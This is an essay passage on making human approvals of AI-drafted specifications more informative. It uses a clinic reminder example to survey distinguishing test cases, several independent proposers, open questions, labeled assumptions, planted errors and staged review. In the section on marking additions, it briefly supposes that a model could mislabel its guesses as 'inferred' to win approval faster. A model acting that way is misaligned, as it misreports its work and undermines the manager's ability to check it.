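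Analysts have professional blind spots as well. Shaw retells Donald Schön's account of efforts to reduce malnutrition in Cali, Colombia, where eight experts from different fields each proposed a different solution. Nutritionists looked for the best diet at current prices, agronomists wanted more farmland and more protein from it, and public health specialists wanted cleaner water. Local officials who heard from only one expert might well have approved that expert's plan, and would have had no reason to think of the other seven.

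It is therefore unfair to compare a model with an ideal analyst. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* describes a study in which AI interviewers made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers, although the interviewees were simulated. The paper also says that AI agents can build several quite different prototypes for stakeholders to compare, in far less time and for far less money than before. A model could show the clinic manager a texting rule, a telephone rule and a mixture of the two within a minute, whereas few clinics could afford to have an analyst work out all three.

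Easily produced alternatives help only if they differ in the right way. Three rules for texting patients at different hours would give the manager more to read but wouldn't remind the manager of the telephone.

Models and analysts differ mostly in degree. A model can try more wordings and learn from far more approvals, but analysts want their clients to sign, and experienced ones also know which phrases help. An analyst can spend a morning at the front desk, much as the researchers spent time on DNV's ships, and overhear the receptionist telephoning a confidential patient. A model with access to the call records could learn some of the same things, but not what the operators in Shaw's chemical plant could smell.

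The lack of independence between a model's outputs comes closer to a difference in kind from human analysts. Ten clinics that use the same model may get nearly the same rule, whereas ten different analysts would each bring their own assumptions. Within one project, the same model may interpret the request, write the program and summarise the program for approval. If it has misunderstood the request, the summary can match the program and both can be wrong. A second analyst might have asked about the confidential clinic, but a second session with the same model may well produce another texting rule.

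The model has an advantage over analysts because its selection can leave a record. Analysts cannot list every option they thought of, but a toolmaker can save every draft that a model wrote before showing one to the manager. This record would reveal a choice among five wordings but not a choice made in training, because a model that had already learned which wordings get approved would write one of them first.

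## Ways of asking that make an approval more informative

A record of discarded drafts can help someone work out later how little an approval meant, but it doesn't help the manager reading the draft now. Toolmakers can do more by changing the question they ask the manager. "Is this rule right?" leaves the manager to think of patients for whom the rule might be wrong, whereas some other questions describe such a patient.

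### Cases that separate two readings

A *distinguishing case* is a concrete situation in which two readings of a specification give different results. In Lahiri's example, people with either reading of "remove duplicates" would approve that phrase, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 they would have to choose between 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a tool called TiCoder that finds such cases automatically:

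1. The user describes a function in a sentence or two.
2. A language model writes several programs that might be what the user wants. It also writes tests, each of which pairs an input with an output.
3. TiCoder runs every program on every test and picks the test that splits the programs most evenly.
4. It asks the user whether the output in that test is right. The user answers yes, no or undefined, which means that the function isn't meant to handle this input.
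5. It discards every program that conflicts with the answer, then returns to step 3 or shows the user the programs that remain.

Suppose six of ten programs keep one copy of each number and four drop every repeated number. All ten agree on the list 1, 2, 3, so asking about it would not help choose between them. On 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 they split six to four, so either answer removes at least four programs. If some of the remaining programs sort the result and others keep the original order, the list 3, 1, 3 would separate them.

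Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people. For each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five. With a plain list of programs, they judged correctly 40% of the time. When TiCoder first asked them about two test results and removed the programs that conflicted with their answers, they judged correctly 84% of the time and took no longer overall. The original paper lists six participants from industry and nine from universities, although Lahiri describes them as professional developers.

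The participants worked from a written task, however, so the study does not show how well cases work when the intent is tacit.

TiCoder can also ask the user to supply the output, but this raised the figure only to 64%, which was not significantly better than the plain list. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer gave 3.

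People may have recognized this answer as right, even though many of them would not have produced it themselves. But the result would be the same if they had simply agreed with the tool, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not always have caught a wrong answer of 3. In another task the tool did propose wrong answers, and everyone rejected them, which is encouraging, though only about five people saw each version of each task.

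Offering several answers at once avoids favouring any of them. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Socrates that does this. In the paper's example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She provides one edited photograph, which fits that rule but also fits a rule that blurs everyone who isn't smiling. Socrates then shows her a description of an imaginary photograph of Alice and two other people, only one of whom is smiling, and she chooses which faces should stay clear.

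In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of these multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply the output themselves. They took an average of 48 seconds per question, compared with 56. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from lucky guesses, which are more likely when there are only a few options.

At the clinic, a tool could ask, "Should this patient, who shares a phone with family, get a text?" Suppose two readings of the request are equally likely, one that texts everybody on the list and one that leaves out patients whose relatives may read the message. If the manager's answers are 90% reliable, one answer makes the reading it favours 0.90 probable. Two independent answers that agree make it

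0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

If the two answers conflict, which happens 18% of the time, the observer's probability returns to 0.50. A single answer has a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with about 3 for the approvals in the earlier invented example.

Such answers can be wrong, and in TiCoder a single wrong answer removes every correct program. If the manager answers five questions with 90% reliability, the chance that all five answers are right is only 0.59. A tool should therefore make a reading less probable after an unfavourable answer rather than discard it. Fakhoury and colleagues also think it essential to let people skip a question.

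The cases on which programs differ also don't always matter to the user. In one of their examples, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Eight programs passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed, but the function was never meant to handle an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which ruled out none of the programs.

The main limit is that the cases come only from readings the model has generated. Suppose there is a third reading, that staff should telephone all patients of the confidential clinic, including those with their own phones. It has a probability of 0.20, and the other two have 0.40 each. If the third reading agrees with the "shared phone" reading on every case the tool presents, the answers can't raise the probability of the "shared phone" reading above 0.67. Barnaby and colleagues did not face this problem, because the intended program was always among the candidates in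 their tests.

A case can also remind people of things they know, a benefit this calculation ignores. A manager who reads about a patient with a shared phone may remember the confidential clinic, and will probably mention it if the tool provides a place to do so.

### Several independent proposers

One model may produce a reading that another misses. The tool can ask several models for a rule separately, compare the results, and turn each difference into a question. If two models propose text messages and one proposes telephone calls, the tool asks the manager to choose between them. This gives the manager alternatives to compare, which a single finished draft does not.

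*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between attempts at a task to write rubrics, the lists of criteria by which a model grades a piece of work. In one example, the task is to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the numbers. Both satisfy the criterion that each total be correct, but only the formulas will update when someone edits a figure. A person who compares them can see that the rubric needs another criterion.

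Rubrics from this system passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote without it. This difference isn't good evidence for independent proposers, because the system built its rubrics from one model's attempts and also had access to a reference solution.

A smaller comparison by Hasanbeig and colleagues is more relevant. They revised the same 259 starting rubrics twice, once using attempts from a single model and once using attempts from three families of models. Each method changed about 30 rubrics, but the two methods overlapped on only nine. AI reviewers examined 19 of the changes that only the varied attempts had prompted, and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. So different proposers exposed different gaps, at least according to other models.

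One of the harmful changes made a rubric accept a mistake that all three model families had made. The clinic's models could also share a mistake, since similar training may give them the same blind spot. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of proposing that some patients should not get a text. The chance that at least one proposes it is 49% if the models are independent, but only 20% if they always make the same choices. The receptionist would be a better third proposer than another model, because the receptionist's knowledge comes from the front desk.

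People also have to read the alternatives. Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, describe a prototype that shows criteria from four models side by side. The user can accept, edit or regenerate them, and the prototype records each choice along with the alternatives. They have not yet tested whether the prototype makes the final criteria more accurate. Four complete lists may well encourage skimming, and asking the manager only about the differences would take less time.

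### Asking before showing

Unlike the questions so far, an open question such as "How do staff contact patients now?" doesn't offer possible answers, so a manager who replies "We ring the confidential clinic's patients" can't merely be agreeing with the model.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of ways for a model to ask people about their preferences. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they liked, when it might be ethical to steal bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. It asked some people open questions, others yes-or-no questions, and others about borderline cases it had invented. Another group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. All 388 participants then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how well GPT-4 could predict their answers.

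GPT-4's questions usually led to better predictions than the paragraphs people wrote themselves. Open questions worked particularly well for articles. Yes-or-no questions were more consistent and did better than the paragraphs in all three subjects, though not always significantly. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Their judgement of a specific case was probably a better guide to what they wanted than their general statement.

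Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no sign that the questioning had changed people's preferences. The groups had only 20 to 30 people each, so a small influence could have gone unnoticed.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) later trained a model to ask better questions about people's taste in films. They took written profiles of people's taste and removed the details one by one, starting with the most specific. They then trained the model to ask for the missing details in the opposite order, so it would ask about genres before directors. But they tested it on simulated users, which were language models that looked up each answer in a complete profile. Such users have no tacit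 knowledge and never forget anything, so the results are weak evidence of whether the clinic manager would remember the telephone.

Open questions still need the right subject. "Is there anything else I should know?" is so broad that the manager may well say no, but a question about how staff reach patients would probably remind them of the telephone habit.

The tool can also ask the manager to record some judgements before seeing a draft. The manager might write a rule or decide what should happen to ten specific patients, and the tool would then point out any conflict with the model's version. A researcher needs these earlier answers to tell whether the manager already had an intention or formed it because of the draft.

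Asking the manager to make decisions about patients is likely to be more useful here than asking for a written rule. The participants in Mircea and colleagues' study wrote first, but a one-sentence requirement contains nothing to compare with most of the additions. The manager's own rule would probably omit the confidential clinic too.

In *ValiAssist*, Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) had 16 programming instructors demonstrate their judgement on particular cases. An instructor edits an AI-written message to one student, perhaps adding an invitation to office hours if the student's code is badly flawed. The tool infers a general rule from the edit and shows how it would apply to other students. The instructor can then accept or change the rule. In a comparison version, instructors described in words the rules they wanted.

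The final messages satisfied 91% of the instructor's own criteria with demonstrations and 57% in the comparison version. One instructor wrote five criteria in the comparison version, never returned to them, and kept accepting messages that broke most of them. With demonstrations, the same instructor made careful edits by hand.

The 91% depends on criteria that the tool had often inferred and the instructor had accepted. If an instructor accepted a criterion that misrepresented their edit, messages that met it would still have counted as successes. The result is stronger evidence that instructors kept checking the output than that the tool understood them.

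People can also abandon a commitment. The pathologists who gave up correct answers had committed to them weeks before they saw the AI's estimates. The tool should therefore keep the manager's earlier decisions and show any conflict with them next to the draft, so that the manager knows about the change. The manager should still be free to change an earlier decision, because the draft may have given them a good reason to.

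### Marking what the model added

A completion can look like a rewording, so the manager may not notice which details are new. The tool can label each part as stated in the request, inferred from it, or assumed. For the clinic's rule, the labels might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remind patients who tend to miss appointments | Stated | The manager's own words |
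| Send the reminder before the appointment | Inferred | A later reminder would be useless |
| Two or more missed visits in the past year | Assumed | Nothing in the request gives a number or period |
| Use a text message | Assumed | Nothing in the request gives a channel |
| Send it 24 hours ahead | Assumed | Nothing in the request gives a time |
| Exceptions: none | Assumed | Nothing in the request rules them out |

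The manager now has four assumptions to check and can skip the line that repeats the request. Waypoint lists assumptions in a similar way, and its users made more corrections with it but spent longer on the plan.

The last row of the table matters most for the confidential patients. Labels mark only what is written, so the manager would normally get no warning when a rule leaves out an exception. The line "Exceptions: none" makes the omission visible, and the manager only has to ask whether the line is true.

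*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether people can correct a model's inferences once they see them. Participants made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred about their tastes or values and could keep or remove each inference.

For the dilemmas, this feedback made the model's predictions of their other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate. For films it made no measurable difference (the change was −0.7 points). Yet participants preferred the description of their tastes that used their feedback to one that did not, and this preference was more than twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. So people can prefer a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better. (The comparison is a little loose, because the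 researchers retuned the model for the accuracy test after participants had judged the descriptions.)

Another group could change the model's estimate of how strongly they liked or disliked something, and their feedback improved the predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. A tool for specifications could likewise offer 12, 24 and 48 hours next to the assumed notice period, so that the manager could correct the number as easily as accept it.

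The model may also mislabel its additions. The tool can reduce this risk for the "stated" label by requiring a quotation from the request, which the manager can check quickly. The line between "inferred" and "assumed" is less clear, and a model could get approval faster by labeling most of its guesses "inferred".

### Planted errors

A toolmaker can also measure how informative a manager's approval is. The tool occasionally inserts a clause known to be wrong into a draft, records whether the manager approves it, and then removes it before it can affect a patient.

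If the manager approves 6 of 20 planted errors, the estimated false-approval rate is 0.30, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.52. With the earlier example's prior of 0.70 and correct-approval rate of 0.95, an approved rule would then be between 81% and 94% likely to be right. If the manager approved the same share of 80 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 0.21 to 0.41. Few managers would tolerate that many, but a company could combine results from many managers to estimate an average rate.

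The estimate is useful only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones. Lahiri similarly says that the artificial mistakes used in automatic tests of specifications should resemble those that people and AI systems actually make. For this reason, Fakhoury and colleagues took the four wrong programs in each task from a model's real output. A toolmaker could likewise plant completions that other managers had rejected, provided this manager would reject them too.

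Tang and colleagues gave instructors criteria with deliberate faults to correct. The corrected criteria were right in 77% of new cases when instructors used the researchers' tool and 32% when they used the comparison version. But the instructors knew the criteria were faulty, so the experiment measured how well they could repair a fault and gives little evidence of how often they would have noticed one.

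Managers who know about the planted errors may read more carefully. This is good for patients, but the estimate then won't apply to managers who don't expect planted errors. Planting errors also makes faults more common, and people who search images miss fewer targets when targets are common.

A more basic problem is that the toolmaker must already know that staff telephone the confidential patients in order to plant a rule that wrongly texts them. Planted errors can test whether managers notice conflicts with known facts, but they can't directly test the unknown knowns that cause silent faults. The false-approval rate for silent faults is probably higher than the rate measured with planted errors.

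### Asking again and watching the system in use

A tool can show the manager the same decision again a few weeks later, with a different number in the draft. A manager who approves 24 hours in March and 48 in April either has no firm view or has changed their mind, and the tool can display a follow-up question to find out which. This takes only a minute or two and can reveal approvals that depended on the number in the draft.

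Watching the system in use is more likely to reveal the telephone habit. For the first week, the clinic could have the system prepare each message but leave the receptionist to send it. At 30 messages a day, the receptionist would see 150 in five working days. By the earlier calculation, that gives them about a 95% chance of coming across at least one confidential patient, whose text they could then stop. But an exception that affects one patient in a thousand would have only a 14% chance of appearing that week.

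*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) describes a way to turn such corrections into a better specification. The method grew out of a business system in which experts corrected wrong outputs as they appeared. If a correction reveals a missing or mistaken rule, an operator must approve it, and the written rules must change before the tool moves to another case. At the clinic, the receptionist's decision to stop one text would lead to a rule about all the confidential patients.

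In one test on an invented application, 8 of 14 cases revealed a gap in the rules. A program rebuilt from the revised rules then handled 17 of 21 new cases correctly, while a program built by replaying the corrected examples handled 14. The difference is small and comes from one run with one model, so it could easily be chance. The eight gaps are more interesting because the rules had presumably looked adequate to the people who wrote them.

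The method only catches mistakes that somebody notices. A receptionist who has released 100 sensible messages may release the next one without reading it, and would then be no better a check than the manager. Some mistakes could also do harm before anyone corrects them, so the clinic should hold messages for review at first rather than send them and wait for complaints.

### Matching the question to the reason for silence

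Different procedures suit the four reasons why people leave knowledge unsaid, and they take very different amounts of time:

| Why the knowledge stays unsaid | Example at the clinic | What is most likely to bring it out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person keeps it back on purpose | Double-booking on busy mornings | Watching the clinic at work, although staff may hide it | Days, mostly an observer's |
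| They do not realise that it matters | Telephoning the confidential clinic's patients | Distinguishing cases, open questions and a line for exceptions | Under a minute for each case, and about five minutes for open questions |
| They cannot put it into words | How many reminders a patient will welcome | Deciding or demonstrating particular cases before seeing a rule | Perhaps ten minutes for a handful of cases |
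| They do not realise that they know it | Small adjustments that staff make without thinking | Watching staff at work and holding messages for review | Days, but little of the manager's time |

Better questions help least with the double-booking, because people may give only guarded answers, however clever the question. Assuring them that nobody will be blamed might help more.

Independent proposers can help with needs that people forget to mention, as long as at least one proposer thinks of them. This method takes little of the manager's time if the manager only has to answer questions about where the proposals differ. Planted errors and repeated questions take up a manager's time without directly improving the rule under review, so they are better suited to toolmakers who want to know how far to trust approvals in general.

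A manager with ten minutes would probably do best to answer an open question about how staff reach patients now, decide five or six cases, and check the line for exceptions. The receptionist could also release the messages for the first week, which would take almost none of the manager's time and might catch a confidential patient the manager had missed.
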